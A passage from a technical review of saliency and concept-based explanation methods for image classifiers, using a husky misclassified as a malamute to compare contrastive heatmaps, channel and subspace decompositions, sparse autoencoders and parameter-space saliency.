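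|---|---|---|---|
| Face | +0.85 | +0.60 | +0.80 |
| Body | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Background | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

Mean contrast stops working with the full list of ImageNet classes. Husky and Samoyed would be two rivals among 999, so together they would subtract only (3.0 + 2.5)/999, or about 0.006, from the heatmap value on the malamute's face. The maps of unrelated classes would make up nearly all of the average, and their positive and negative values partly cancel. Wang and Wang found that mean-contrast maps looked almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM maps on a network that recognises 200 bird species. Eriksson and colleagues found the same.

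Max contrast has the opposite weakness, because it compares only the top two classes. Their maps are exact negatives of each other, so drawing both adds no information. In one of Wang and Wang's bird photographs, the head supported both the first choice, groove-billed ani, and the third, shiny cowbird. The weighted version showed that the head favoured the cowbird more, but max contrast couldn't show this because it left out the cowbird.

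For a known error, though, it is often better to subtract the score for the true class from the score for the predicted one, leaving out all other classes. Malamute minus husky gives +0.6 for the face, +0.1 for the body and −0.1 for the background, which add up to 0.6, the margin by which malamute beat husky. The weighted contrast also includes evidence about Samoyeds, which is irrelevant to this comparison. Max contrast subtracts the strongest rival, which may not be the true class. If "husky" had come fourth, max contrast would have explained why malamute beat some other breed.

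### What a reproduction confirmed

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the main experiments with their own code. In one, they trained VGG-16 on the 200 bird species and selected pictures in which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They then blurred each picture except the areas that a map scored as positive for a class, and did the same for the negative areas. They always blurred the same number of pixels for plain and weighted maps.

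They measured the result by relative probability, which is a class's probability divided by the sum for the top two classes. If a map separates the two, keeping a class's positive areas should raise its relative probability, and keeping its negative areas should lower it. These are the averages for Grad-CAM:

| Class explained | Original picture | Positive areas kept, plain | Positive areas kept, weighted | Negative areas kept, plain | Negative areas kept, weighted |
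|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Runner-up | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The runner-up's rise from 0.288 to 0.461 with plain Grad-CAM proves little, because its relative probability also rose, to 0.402, when only the areas that plain Grad-CAM scored *against* it were kept. Blurring destroys information, and a network that can no longer tell two birds apart will tend to give them similar probabilities, which moves the runner-up towards 0.5. With the weighted maps, the runner-up rose well past 0.5 when the areas scored for it were kept and fell below its starting value when the areas scored against it were kept, which blurring alone wouldn't do. Wang and Wang's own figures for the same test were similar, rising from 0.290 to 0.406 with plain Grad-CAM and to 0.776 with the weighted form.

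Eriksson and colleagues qualify this success. They say the weighted map would be expected to do better than a logit map on a test that measures probability, because the probability is what it explains. They also regard the method more as an explanation of existing practice than as an invention, since researchers had already drawn maps from softmax outputs and the Grad-CAM paper mentions the option.

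Another experiment changed every pixel of ImageNet photographs very slightly, in the direction indicated by each map. Eriksson and colleagues confirmed that plain gradients and mean contrast mainly raised the target's logit, while weighted and max contrast raised its probability and the network's accuracy. To get these results, they had to correct an equation in the original paper, and they learned from Wang and Wang that the actual limit on the changes was three times the published one.

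Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of Wang and Wang's heatmaps. Theirs had much larger negative areas, and in every example they selected, plain Grad-CAM without ReLU marked more of the picture as negative than as positive. Wang and Wang had reported the reverse. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two teams turned numbers into colours differently, but the original paper doesn't describe that step. The numbers from the blurring test are therefore more reliable than any impression from the published pictures.

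Their weighted map for the top class in one bird photograph strongly emphasized a few background spots, a hint that the network was using something other than the bird. So a contrast can also show that a heatmap was less reassuring than it looked.

Grad-CAM maps from vision transformers were mostly unrelated to the picture. A method that traces the network's attention back through its layers did better, marking the noodles for "pad thai" and the rice for a rice dish in the same photograph. The weighted version showed more detail.

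### When the network is confidently wrong

The blurring test left out pictures with one dominant class, and Eriksson and colleagues ran it separately on those. The first choice had an average relative probability of 0.985 on these pictures. Keeping its positive areas gave 0.981 with plain Grad-CAM and 0.979 with the weighted form, so the contrast made almost no difference for positive evidence. The weighted maps also looked like ordinary ones.

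This is a problem because confident errors are often the ones that most need explaining. The formula for the weights suggests a reason. If the wrong class has a probability of 0.985 and the true class 0.001, the true class gets a weight of 0.001/0.015, or about 0.07, and other rivals account for the remaining 93% of what the method subtracts. Eriksson and colleagues think those rivals' maps largely cancel one another out. They also found that gradients tend to be larger for classes with higher logits, so the dominant class's map would outweigh the rest anyway.

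The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ also causes a numerical problem. It is only about 0.015 at a probability of 0.985, and if the computer rounds the probability to 1, the gradient is zero and there is no map.

Explaining the difference between two logits, $y^{\text{malamute}} - y^{\text{husky}}$, instead of a probability avoids both problems. The true class then gets full weight, however low its predicted probability. The method takes one backward pass, and the only other requirement is to leave out ReLU, which would discard the negative values and so hide everything that favoured the husky.

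### Letting classes compete for each pixel

Walter and colleagues compare classes separately at every point of the picture. Their method, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, works with existing heatmap methods. The first version of the paper, from 2025, sets it out in three steps:

1. Draw a map for each class in a chosen set.
2. At each pixel, apply softmax to the classes' scores, after multiplying them by ten to exaggerate the differences. Each class gets a share of the pixel, and the shares add up to 1.
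3. Multiply each class's original score by its share. Set the result to zero unless the share is more than 0.01 above an equal split.

In symbols, with $H_c$ as the map for class $c$ and $t = 0.1$, the share of pixel $(i,j)$ is:

$$M_c(i,j) = \frac{e^{H_c(i,j)/t}}{\sum_k e^{H_k(i,j)/t}}$$

For the three sled dogs, an equal split is 0.33, so a class needs a share above about 0.34 to keep a part of the picture:

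| Part of the picture | Husky's share | Malamute's share | Samoyed's share | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Malamute |
| Body | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | Samoyed |
| Background | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | Husky |

The malamute map now contains only the face, as it should. The husky map contains only the background, with a score of 0.2 × 0.58, or 0.12. This is correct in that the background is the only part where husky was ahead. But if software then stretches the map to full brightness, the network will appear to have recognised the husky by the snow, although the face contributed most to the husky score, with 3.0 of the 5.2 points.

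The shares also depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by 3.6 first would lower malamute's share of the face from 1.00 to 0.81. If software rescaled each breed's map separately to a maximum of 1, as it usually does, all three breeds would tie on the face and none would exceed an equal split by enough. The face would then disappear from every map, even though it decided the answer, so the maps need a common scale before the shares are computed.

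One advantage of competition over subtraction is that related classes can both keep a feature they share, provided the set also contains classes without it. In a set of five classes, an equal split is 0.20, so two classes that tie for a feature at 0.50 each would both keep it. Walter and colleagues show this with a notebook computer and its keyboard. To make room for shared features, they suggest including the most probable classes along with the least probable one. In 2019, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* also made classes compete for pixels, and tried to play down those that several classes shared without removing all of them.

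The latest version reports the improvements of up to a factor of two mentioned earlier. The first version gives more detailed figures. On the four-picture squares, competition raised the share of a ResNet-50 map in the correct quarter from 0.72 to 0.91 for Grad-CAM, and from 0.35 to 0.89 for guided backpropagation. The guided backpropagation result is surprising because that method's maps barely depend on the class. Evidently the maps still contained small differences that indicated the correct quarter, and competition amplified them.

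Other tests in the first version showed much less change. In ordinary photographs with several objects, the share of the map on the correct object rose by an average of only 0.04. On an insertion test, Grad-CAM's score rose from 0.73 to 0.74 with ResNet-50 and fell from 0.54 to 0.51 with a vision transformer. Walter and colleagues think insertion tests give higher scores to maps that cover a whole object, while their maps mark the parts that distinguish one class from another. For a coffee mug, their map emphasised the handle for "coffee mug" and the shape of the cup for "beer glass". The ordinary maps for the two classes were nearly identical.

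A photograph of a cougar better shows how this can help with diagnosis. The network gave "cougar" a probability of 0.99. With ordinary guided backpropagation, removing the pixels marked for "cougar" lowered this to 0.00, but so did removing the pixels marked for "lynx". After competition, removing the cougar pixels still lowered it to 0.00, while removing the lynx pixels lowered it only to 0.88. Competition had separated the evidence that mattered for "cougar" from evidence that didn't. This is only one example, though, and the network had classified the picture correctly.

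### Other ways to draw a contrast

The CASE method removes whatever the target has in common with the classes the network most often confuses with it. It averages the gradients of three such classes, which gives $r$, and removes from the target's gradient $g$ the part that points in the same direction as $r$:

$$g_{\text{rest}} = g - \frac{g \cdot r}{r \cdot r}\, r$$

The dot stands for the sum of the products of matching entries. The remaining gradient then goes into a map much as in Grad-CAM. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

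This differs from subtraction in two ways that matter when the classifier is wrong. If every feature counted 1.2 times as much for "malamute" as for its rivals, the gradients would point in the same direction and the CASE map would be blank, although malamute would be clearly ahead. The researchers found no blank maps among 4,774, all from correctly classified pictures. Adding the same amount to every class's gradient also changes a CASE map without changing the prediction, an ambiguity that the weighted contrast removes.

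CASE's more distinct maps weren't clearly more faithful, either. On ResNet-50, covering the 5% of pixels that CASE highlighted most lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.141, not significantly different from Grad-CAM's 0.136. On VGG-19 the drop was 0.132, significantly less than LayerCAM's 0.154 and Score-CAM's 0.147. According to the CASE paper, the features that distinguish a class from others aren't always the ones whose removal lowers its probability most. Results were similar with one, three, five and ten rivals.

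Contrastive relevance propagation, which Gu, Yang and Tresp introduced in 2018, applies the idea to layer-wise relevance propagation by comparing the target's relevance with that of other classes. Wang and Wang describe it as a form of mean contrast. A later variant starts the backward pass from the softmax gradient, which brings it closer to Wang and Wang's weighted form. Neither version can recover information that the underlying method discards. If relevance propagation gives two classes almost the same map, subtracting one from the other leaves mostly noise.

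CWOX, which Xie and colleagues published in 2023, is meant to explain all of a network's top classes together. It clusters the classes that the network tends to confuse, then looks for what distinguishes each class from the others in its cluster. For an image of a husky pulling a sled, one cluster might contain the sled dogs and another "dogsled", so evidence for a dog and evidence for a particular breed would appear in separate maps. The CASE researchers object that the clusters come from a separate analysis, which could make the method brittle.

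*DiffCAM* (2025) compares a picture with a reference group of pictures instead of comparing class scores. It finds the direction that best separates the picture's features from those of the group. For the misclassified husky, the group could be huskies that the network classified correctly, and the map would then mark what was unusual about this one. This may be closer to what an engineer wants to know, but an unusual feature isn't necessarily the one that changed the answer.

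Some researchers check whether heatmaps highlight the differences that experts recognise. For each bird species, *Finer CAM* (2025) picked the three labelled attributes, such as colours and shapes, that most distinguish it from its closest relative, then checked whether the maps highlighted them. This is a sensible test of whether a map is useful to a birdwatcher, but a weaker test of faithfulness, because the network may tell the two species apart by something that isn't on the list.

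In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh attribute the problems with ordinary maps to the same two faults: arbitrary shifts in the logits and the mixing of positive with negative evidence. But they add a new output branch to the network to produce better maps. Using those maps to explain an error that has already happened would still require showing that the new branch reflects what the original output did.

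### The choice of rival changes the map

Each rival produces a different map for the same prediction. For comparison, suppose "teapot" gets no evidence from any part of the husky photograph and has a low logit only because of its bias:

| Part of the picture | Malamute minus husky | Malamute minus Samoyed | Malamute minus teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | +0.6 | +1.1 | +3.6 |
| Body | +0.1 | −0.1 | +2.1 |
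| Background | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

The last column is the ordinary malamute map. In effect, it shows why the network chose "malamute" over something with no evidence at all, so it looks convincing but reveals little about the error.

Dependence on the rival is a fault only if the caption doesn't name the rival, because "Why malamute and not husky?" and "Why malamute and not Samoyed?" are different questions. In practice, somebody monitoring a classifier doesn't know the true class and has to guess it. The runner-up is a reasonable guess when the classifier confuses similar classes. In the tree-bark study, it was the true species in about 64 of 88 errors. It is a poor guess when the network is far off. Someone could also pick, on purpose or not, whichever rival gives the most sensible-looking map. Setting the rule for choosing rivals before looking at the maps guards against this.

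Subtraction also removes shared features, which are sometimes the important ones. Suppose the network had labelled the husky "malamute" partly because it mistook a fur-trimmed hood for a dog's head. If the hood supported every sled-dog class equally, it would cancel out of the malamute-minus-husky contrast and appear only in the ordinary map. A contrast therefore supplements the ordinary maps.

A heatmap can also make small differences look large. Software will color the husky's face just as red for a lead of 0.006 as for one of 0.6. Printing the logit gap and the largest cell value beside the map is easy and prevents this misreading.

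The evidence has a more serious gap. Walter and colleagues took their four-picture squares from *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), and these fairly test whether a map can find the zebra when a bison is in the next quarter. But the two animals are in different places and usually look different. When a husky is mistaken for a malamute, the evidence for both is on one face, and a map that covered the whole dog would score perfectly on the squares but wouldn't help at all here. The CASE researchers kept only correctly classified pictures. The bird tests presumably included some errors, since the top two classes were often close, but neither team reports errors separately.

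There are good mathematical reasons to use a contrast between classes on a misclassified picture, and results on other pictures are encouraging, but there are hardly any measurements on errors themselves. A simple test would be to take a few hundred errors, blur the regions that favour the predicted class over the true one, and count how often the label changes to the true class. This could be compared with blurring an equal area chosen by an ordinary heatmap or at random. User studies would be needed to test whether contrasts help people diagnose errors better.

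Even an accurate contrast can't show detail smaller than the map's cells. If one cell covers the whole face, the reader learns that the face decided the answer, but not that the network got the markings right and the eyes wrong.

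## Finding out what the model detected in the highlighted region

A heatmap can highlight the husky's face without showing which property of the face misled the network. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, distinguish between where the important features are and what they are. In one example, a network sorted three portraits into age groups, and all three heatmaps mark the area around the eyes. The network had responded to large irises and round eyes for the group aged 3 to 7, to the visible whites of the eyes and the eyebrows for the group aged 25 to 32, and mostly to wrinkles for the group over 60.

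Colour is especially hard to identify from a heatmap. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a small network on cats and dogs after adding a red patch to most of the cats and a blue one to most of the dogs. It scored 96.5% on test pictures with the same pattern and 54% when the patch colours were random. When they grouped the pictures by the network's activations, 4,576 of the 4,578 pictures in one group had a blue patch, which revealed the network's reliance on colour. But they note that these groups show correlations and don't prove what caused an answer.

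### Giving each channel its own map

Achtibat and colleagues' method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), splits a heatmap by channel. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a logit to the pixels. An ordinary relevance map adds up everything that passed through all the channels, while CRP follows one channel at a time:

1. Choose a class and a layer, and pass the class's logit back to that layer as usual.
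2. Add up the relevance within each channel. The total is the channel's contribution to the logit.
3. Pick one channel, set the relevance of all the others in that layer to zero, and continue back to the pixels. This gives a map for that channel alone.
4. Search a collection of pictures for those in which the channel was most relevant to the class. Crop each one to the part that the channel's own map marks.

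The third step changes the usual rule for passing relevance from unit $j$ to unit $i$ in the layer below:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{h} a_h w_{hj}}\; m_j R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting it to unit $j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ has received. The fraction is unit $i$'s share of the input to unit $j$. CRP adds only the factor $m_j$, which is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to the chosen channel and 0 otherwise.

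If the husky's markings and eye colour have separate channels, CRP produces a map for each. Achtibat and colleagues rank channels from highest to lowest relevance, which would put the eye-colour channel at the bottom because its total is negative. To diagnose an error, it is better to rank channels by the absolute value of their contribution, or by the difference between their contributions to the two classes.

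Achtibat and colleagues' closest published parallel to the husky example involves laptops and remote controls. Four channels of a VGG-16 network responded to buttons or keys, and on a photograph of a remote control their active regions partly overlapped. But in the explanation of the "remote control" logit, two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, and one for rectangular keyboard keys had negative relevance. In the explanation of the "laptop" logit for a photograph of a laptop, the signs were almost reversed.

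People have to infer what a channel means from its example pictures. In a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlighted mainly the head, but CRP ranked a dotted texture on the body as the most relevant feature. Achtibat and colleagues named this channel "dots" and others "red spot" and "black eyes", but acknowledge that these names rest on their "subjective understanding" of the examples. A channel whose examples all show dark canine eyes might respond to the colour, the contrast with pale fur or the round shape. Someone who already suspects eye colour will probably choose that explanation. Testing the channel on pictures of dark-eyed dogs with dark fur, or of blue-eyed dogs, would help separate these possibilities.

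In a user study, Achtibat and colleagues asked people whether a black border around a picture had influenced a network's answer. People who saw CRP maps with examples were right 89.1% of the time when the border had influenced the answer and 72.6% of the time when it hadn't. With Grad-CAM, people were right 74.9% and 52.6% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Each group had only 25 people, and the CRP group rated its explanations the least clear. The study also doesn't test the husky problem, because the border occupies its own part of the picture.

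### One channel with several meanings

CRP works best when each channel detects one thing, but many channels detect several. Achtibat and colleagues found several channels in VGG-16 that responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The channels seemed to detect white strokes when example pictures were chosen by activation, but the examples chosen by relevance mostly showed written characters. One of these channels, number 361, also helped the network recognise whistles, mops and screws from similar watermarks, but it responded to the whiskers for "puma" and to the web for "spider web".

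The name "watermark" would therefore be wrong for a puma, even though it fits most of the examples. It is safer to look at separate examples for the predicted class, the true class and a few others. The things this channel responds to all have thin, pale lines, but other channels, called polysemantic, respond to things with no obvious connection.

The reverse problem is that one property can be spread over several channels. Suppose the husky's face activates two channels, A at 3 and B at 1, and neither matches a property that a person would name. The markings correspond to the combination 0.8A + 0.6B, and the eye colour to 0.6A − 0.8B. The same face can then be split in two ways:

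| Part of the face's score | Husky | Malamute | Malamute minus husky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | +0.90 | +3.48 | +2.58 |
| Channel B | +2.10 | +0.12 | −1.98 |
| Markings | +4.50 | +3.00 | −1.50 |
| Eye colour | −1.50 | +0.60 | +2.10 |

Each pair of rows adds up to 3.0 for husky, 3.6 for malamute and a difference of 0.6. But in the split by channel, nothing on the face counts against "husky". The evidence against it appears only when the activations are split along the right combinations of channels, which researchers call directions in feature space.

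### Separating a prediction into relevant subspaces

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, developed a way to find such directions automatically. A subspace here is a small group of directions that belong together. The method works as follows:

1. Run the network on many pictures of one class and record the activations at a middle layer. Chormai and colleagues used 500 pictures and 20 random positions in each, which gave 10,000 lists of activations.
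2. For each list $a$, calculate a matching list $c$ that describes how strongly the class's logit responds to each activation. With relevance propagation, each entry of $c$ is a unit's relevance divided by its activation.
3. Divide the feature space into subspaces at right angles to one another, and calculate how much each one contributes to the logit.
4. Adjust the directions until each subspace is highly relevant for some of the pictures and no subspace takes most of the relevance.
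5. Pass each subspace's contribution back to the pixels separately, which gives one map per subspace.

The contribution of subspace $k$ is:

$$R_k = (U_k^{\top} a)^{\top} (U_k^{\top} c)$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the directions in the subspace. The first bracket measures how strongly the picture activates them, and the second measures how much the logit responds to them. In the husky example, the face activates the markings direction at 3.0 and the husky logit's response is 1.5, so the contribution is +4.5. For eye colour, the activation is 1.0 and the response is −1.5, so the contribution is −1.5.

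Chormai and colleagues call the method disentangled relevant subspace analysis. A simpler version, principal relevant component analysis, finds only the subspace with the highest average relevance. It is useful for reducing an explanation to its main part, but it wouldn't separate markings from eye colour.

The full method produced four maps for "basketball" in a VGG-16 network, which marked the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. A second test used six kinds of butterfly. One subspace responded to white dots, which both monarchs and admirals have, another to the monarch's orange and black wing texture, and a third to the admiral's orange pattern. If a network mistook an admiral for a monarch, these maps could show whether the shared dots or the monarch's texture had supported the wrong answer, even though both lie on the wings. Chormai and colleagues didn't test this on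 misclassified butterflies.

The researchers used the method to correct errors involving cartons. VGG-16 had learned to associate watermarks in Chinese characters with the class "carton", and one of the four subspaces for that class picked up the watermarks. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the pictures from similar classes, such as crates and envelopes, reduced accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's unusually high contributions from the carton score then raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. So the subspace contained evidence that had caused some of the errors, but it also contained other contributions, especially negative ones, which means it wasn't a pure watermark detector.

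The method counts only positive contributions while it adjusts the directions. It might therefore miss the eye-colour direction on brown-eyed huskies, because that direction lowers the husky logit and would add nothing to the quantity being maximised. Using the malamute logit, or the malamute logit minus the husky logit, would make the contribution positive.

In their main numerical test, Chormai and colleagues used a form of deletion that removes patches instead of single pixels. On one VGG-16 network, a single ordinary map scored 5.97 and the four learned maps scored 2.81, where lower is better. Four maps from random directions scored 4.07, so more than half of the improvement came simply from splitting the explanation into four. Maps also score better when they mark different places, so the test works well for separating a ball from a basketball court but poorly for separating two properties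 of the same face.

The fact that the contributions add up to the logit isn't evidence that the directions are meaningful, either. Rotating the two directions in the husky example by any angle would leave the totals at 3.0 and 3.6. Someone could keep trying different layers or numbers of subspaces until one of the maps seemed to show eye colour, and the contributions would still add up to the logit.

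### Splitting the gap between two classes

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, combine this kind of splitting with the contrast from the previous section. They take the activations for one class and break them down into ten recurring patterns, or concepts, none of which can have a negative strength. They then use integrated gradients to divide the gap between two logits among the concepts. Only a linear layer follows the one they analyse, so the result amounts to a simple product:

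$$\text{contribution of concept } i = u_i \, (v_i^{a} - v_i^{b})$$

Here $u_i$ is the strength of the concept in the picture, and $v_i^{a}$ and $v_i^{b}$ are the amounts by which one unit of it raises the logits of classes $a$ and $b$. The sign shows which class the concept favours.

Visser and colleagues also report the two halves separately. In the husky example, the markings would count as mostly shared evidence because they raise both logits. The eye colour raises one logit and lowers the other, so it separates them.

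Visser and colleagues' main example is another pair of similar dogs, the beagle and the English foxhound, which a ResNet-50 often confused. Several beagle concepts strongly affected both logits, but the effects partly cancelled, and they interpret these concepts as general evidence for a dog or a hound. One concept clearly favoured the foxhound, although a standard ranking would have presented it as a feature of beagles. When they compared beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confused less often, more of the concepts raised the beagle logit while barely affecting the ridgeback logit. This suggests that the network confuses beagles with foxhounds because it has fewer features that tell them apart.

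Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two concepts with the highest contrastive scores changed the logit gap more than removing two random ones. The advantage over a standard importance ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival class. The breakdown into ten concepts loses some information, so Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the scores. The concepts also came from pictures of only one class, so a feature found only in foxhounds could be missing from the beagle's list. For a misclassified husky, it would make sense to extract concepts from both breeds together.

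Herdt and Otero Baguer tested in another way whether a network uses the features their method extracts for a class. For each ImageNet class, they used the method's explanation to select six crops from pictures that a ResNet-50 did not assign to that class, then combined the crops into one image. The network assigned the combined image to the intended class for 710 of the 1,000 classes. This is good evidence that the extracted features are often enough to make the network choose a class, but it doesn't show that they determined its choice for any particular misclassified photograph.

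### Sparse autoencoders

Ten concepts are few enough to inspect but may be too few to separate eye colour from the rest of a face. A sparse autoencoder offers thousands. This small network learns to represent another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature has one meaning, even if the original channels don't.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds such a set into an image classifier whose layers allow every logit to be split exactly into contributions from the features. In one example, the classifier labelled a photograph of basketball "volleyball", and the ordinary heatmaps for the two classes didn't make clear why. Four features were among the top twelve contributors to both logits: a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. The paper also shows one feature that supported only "volleyball" and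 one that supported only "basketball".

This explains why both sports got high scores, but not why volleyball won. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues give each contribution as a percentage of the positive evidence for that class, so one class's figures can't be subtracted from the other's, and negative evidence doesn't appear. A list of each feature's contribution to the difference between the two logits would better explain why volleyball won. The method also explains only classifiers built this way. If an ordinary network made the error, a replacement built this way may not repeat it.

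Naming thousands of features by hand is slow. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried a program that matches each feature to a common English word. It named the ball feature "balls" and the jersey feature "jerseys", but it called the limbs "flexible" and the person in a sports shirt "rugby". These were the best of three suggestions for each feature, so a fully automatic system might do worse.

The features also vary from one autoencoder to another. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues changed how many features could be active at once, the similarity between the resulting sets of features was 0.76 at an earlier layer and 0.70 at a late one. If a feature for brown eyes appears in only one of several sets, it is weak evidence for an explanation based on eye colour.

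*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) found features that matched recognisable parts of aircraft, but some features still had several meanings, and their locations were coarse. A feature's location can also be misleading in vision transformers, because every patch of the picture exchanges information with the others. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) found that the patches where a feature is most active often differ from the patches that cause it to activate. One feature seemed to detect an open mouth but also required eyes and a nose, so the paper describes it as a "roaring face". It recommends tracing each feature's activation back to the pixels before naming the feature.

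*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) looks for features that distinguish CLIP's errors from its correct answers across whole datasets. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. The paper uses an autoencoder with 49,152 features and trains a second network to predict, from the 300 most active features for each picture, whether CLIP's answer was right.

On ImageNet, the second network ranked a correct answer above a wrong one in 81.4% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance. It did so in 85.6% of pairs on CIFAR-100 and 93.9% on CIFAR-10, two datasets of smaller images. Predictions from CLIP's original activations were worse on all three datasets. When CLIP was wrong, class-specific features tended to be weaker and ambiguous or style-related features stronger.

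For the husky, this pattern would mean weak activity in breed-specific features and strong activity in features that many breeds share. However, the errors in the study included pictures that Ma and colleagues had blurred, made noisy, oversaturated or attacked, and those changes may explain some of the increase in style-related features. They also trained the autoencoder partly to predict errors, so its features may predict errors well even if CLIP didn't use them to choose a class.

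A large set of features also makes it easier to find one that fits the explanation a researcher already expects. Among 49,152 features, several will probably relate to eyes. One safeguard is to decide in advance to examine, say, the ten features with the largest contributions to the logit gap, and to report all ten. Another is to have someone name the features from their example pictures before seeing the misclassified photograph.

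### Starting from the filters responsible for an error

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, start from the network's weights instead of its activations. Their method, parameter-space saliency, looks for the filters most responsible for an error, where a filter is the set of weights that produces one channel. It then looks for the pixels that affect those filters:

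1. Calculate the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. Find how sensitive it is to each weight, ignoring the sign.
2. Average these sensitivities within each filter, which gives the filter a score $\bar{s}_k$.
3. Compare the score with the filter's usual score on other pictures: $\hat{s}_k = (\bar{s}_k - \mu_k)/\sigma_k$. Here $\mu_k$ is the filter's average over a validation set and $\sigma_k$ its standard deviation.
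4. Take the ten filters with the highest $\hat{s}_k$, and mark the pixels where a small change would most affect how far these filters stand out from the rest.

The third step is necessary because some filters, especially in early layers, affect the loss on almost every picture.

Levin and colleagues tested the first three steps on all the ImageNet validation pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Switching off the 100 highest-scoring filters lowered confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. Switching off about 30 filters corrected the most errors, but still only 12%. So the method finds filters that contribute to errors, but switching them off usually doesn't produce the right answer. In another test, adjusting 150 filters (about 0.6% of the total) on a single misclassified picture corrected as many misclassified pictures as adjusting the whole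 network, though such adjustments also caused new errors.

Pictures with similar filter scores often involved the same two classes. One group contained beagles labelled "basset hound" and basset hounds labelled "beagle". Levin and colleagues noticed that these photographs were taken from a high angle or left out the legs, which hid the difference in leg length between the breeds. A heatmap can't mark legs that aren't in the picture, so comparing similar errors can reveal something that a single heatmap can't show.

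But the grouping is less surprising than it looks, because two pictures that involve the same pair of breeds would tend to have similar scores anyway. The loss calculation starts from the difference between the network's probabilities and the true label, and ignoring signs removes the information about which breed was mistaken for which. People came up with the explanation about legs by looking at the photographs, and they may have overlooked other similarities.

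Levin and colleagues also compared their pixel maps with Grad-CAM maps for the predicted class on a selection of misclassified photographs:

| Apparent source of the error | Grad-CAM | Parameter-space saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the labelled object | Marks the whole object | Marks particular features of it |
| Another object in the picture | Marks mainly that object | Marks that object, and sometimes parts of the labelled one |
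| The background or a combination of things | Still marks the labelled object | Marks the background or parts of other objects |

For example, in a photograph of a great white shark that the network labelled "killer whale", their method marked a boat and the sky much more strongly than Grad-CAM did. Masking experiments suggested that areas away from the shark contributed to the error.

The comparison consists of examples without scores. Grad-CAM explained only the predicted class, while parameter-space saliency also used the true label, so a Grad-CAM map of the difference between the predicted and true classes would have been a fairer comparison. Grad-CAM's map also has only 7 by 7 cells at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, so it could hardly have picked out a dog's ears. Part of parameter-space saliency's advantage therefore comes from using pixels instead of cells.

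Parameter-space saliency might mark the misclassified husky's eyes where Grad-CAM marks the whole face. But because it ignores signs, its map wouldn't show whether the eyes had supported "malamute" or counted against "husky". It also wouldn't show whether the filters had responded to the colour of the eyes or their shape. Distinguishing colour from shape would require example pictures for each of the ten filters, chosen as in Concept Relevance Propagation.

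## Testing a suspected cause by editing the image and searching the training data

Suppose the channel maps in the previous section suggested that the husky's brown eyes led the network to answer "malamute". That would still be a guess, and another heatmap might not show whether it was right. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that for a class of explanation methods, inferring a model's behaviour from the scores can be no better than random guessing.

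The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the picture and its output for a reference. It is linear if adding two models together also adds their scores. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, which scores a feature by its average effect when it is added to different combinations of the other features.

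A small invented case shows the problem. Two networks respond only to how dark a dog's eyes are, and the reference picture has a darkness of 0:

| Eye darkness | Malamute's lead in network A | Malamute's lead in network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 (the photograph) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A complete method has to give eye darkness a score of 0.6 in both networks. But lightening the eyes to 0.3 would halve malamute's lead in network A and double it in network B, and nobody could tell which from the score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen with many features if the type of model is flexible enough, and neural networks easily are.

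A real network may behave more like A than B, so the theorems don't mean that these methods always fail. But in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests on images, all five methods performed close to random guessing. Their main text doesn't mention Grad-CAM, and the theorems don't apply to it because its scores don't add up in the required way after ReLU. That isn't evidence that Grad-CAM does better.

One recommended approach is to decide exactly what one wants to know, then run the model on inputs that can answer the question. Here the question could be whether this network would have answered "husky" if the dog's eyes had been blue. The test has to use the same network that made the error, because if brown eyes and dark markings usually occur together in the training pictures, a retrained copy might rely on the markings instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are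 correlated, no method can rank all of them faithfully and still give the same ranking for every equally good model.

### Hiding the eyes

One can hide the suspected feature, keep only that feature, or replace it. In the invented example from earlier, the eyes contributed −1.5 to the husky logit and +0.6 to the malamute logit. Suppose that blue eyes would contribute +1.0 and −0.5, and that hidden parts contribute nothing. The edits would then have these results:

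| Edit | Husky | Malamute | Malamute's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 5.8 | +0.6 |
| Hide the eyes | 6.7 | 5.2 | −1.5 |
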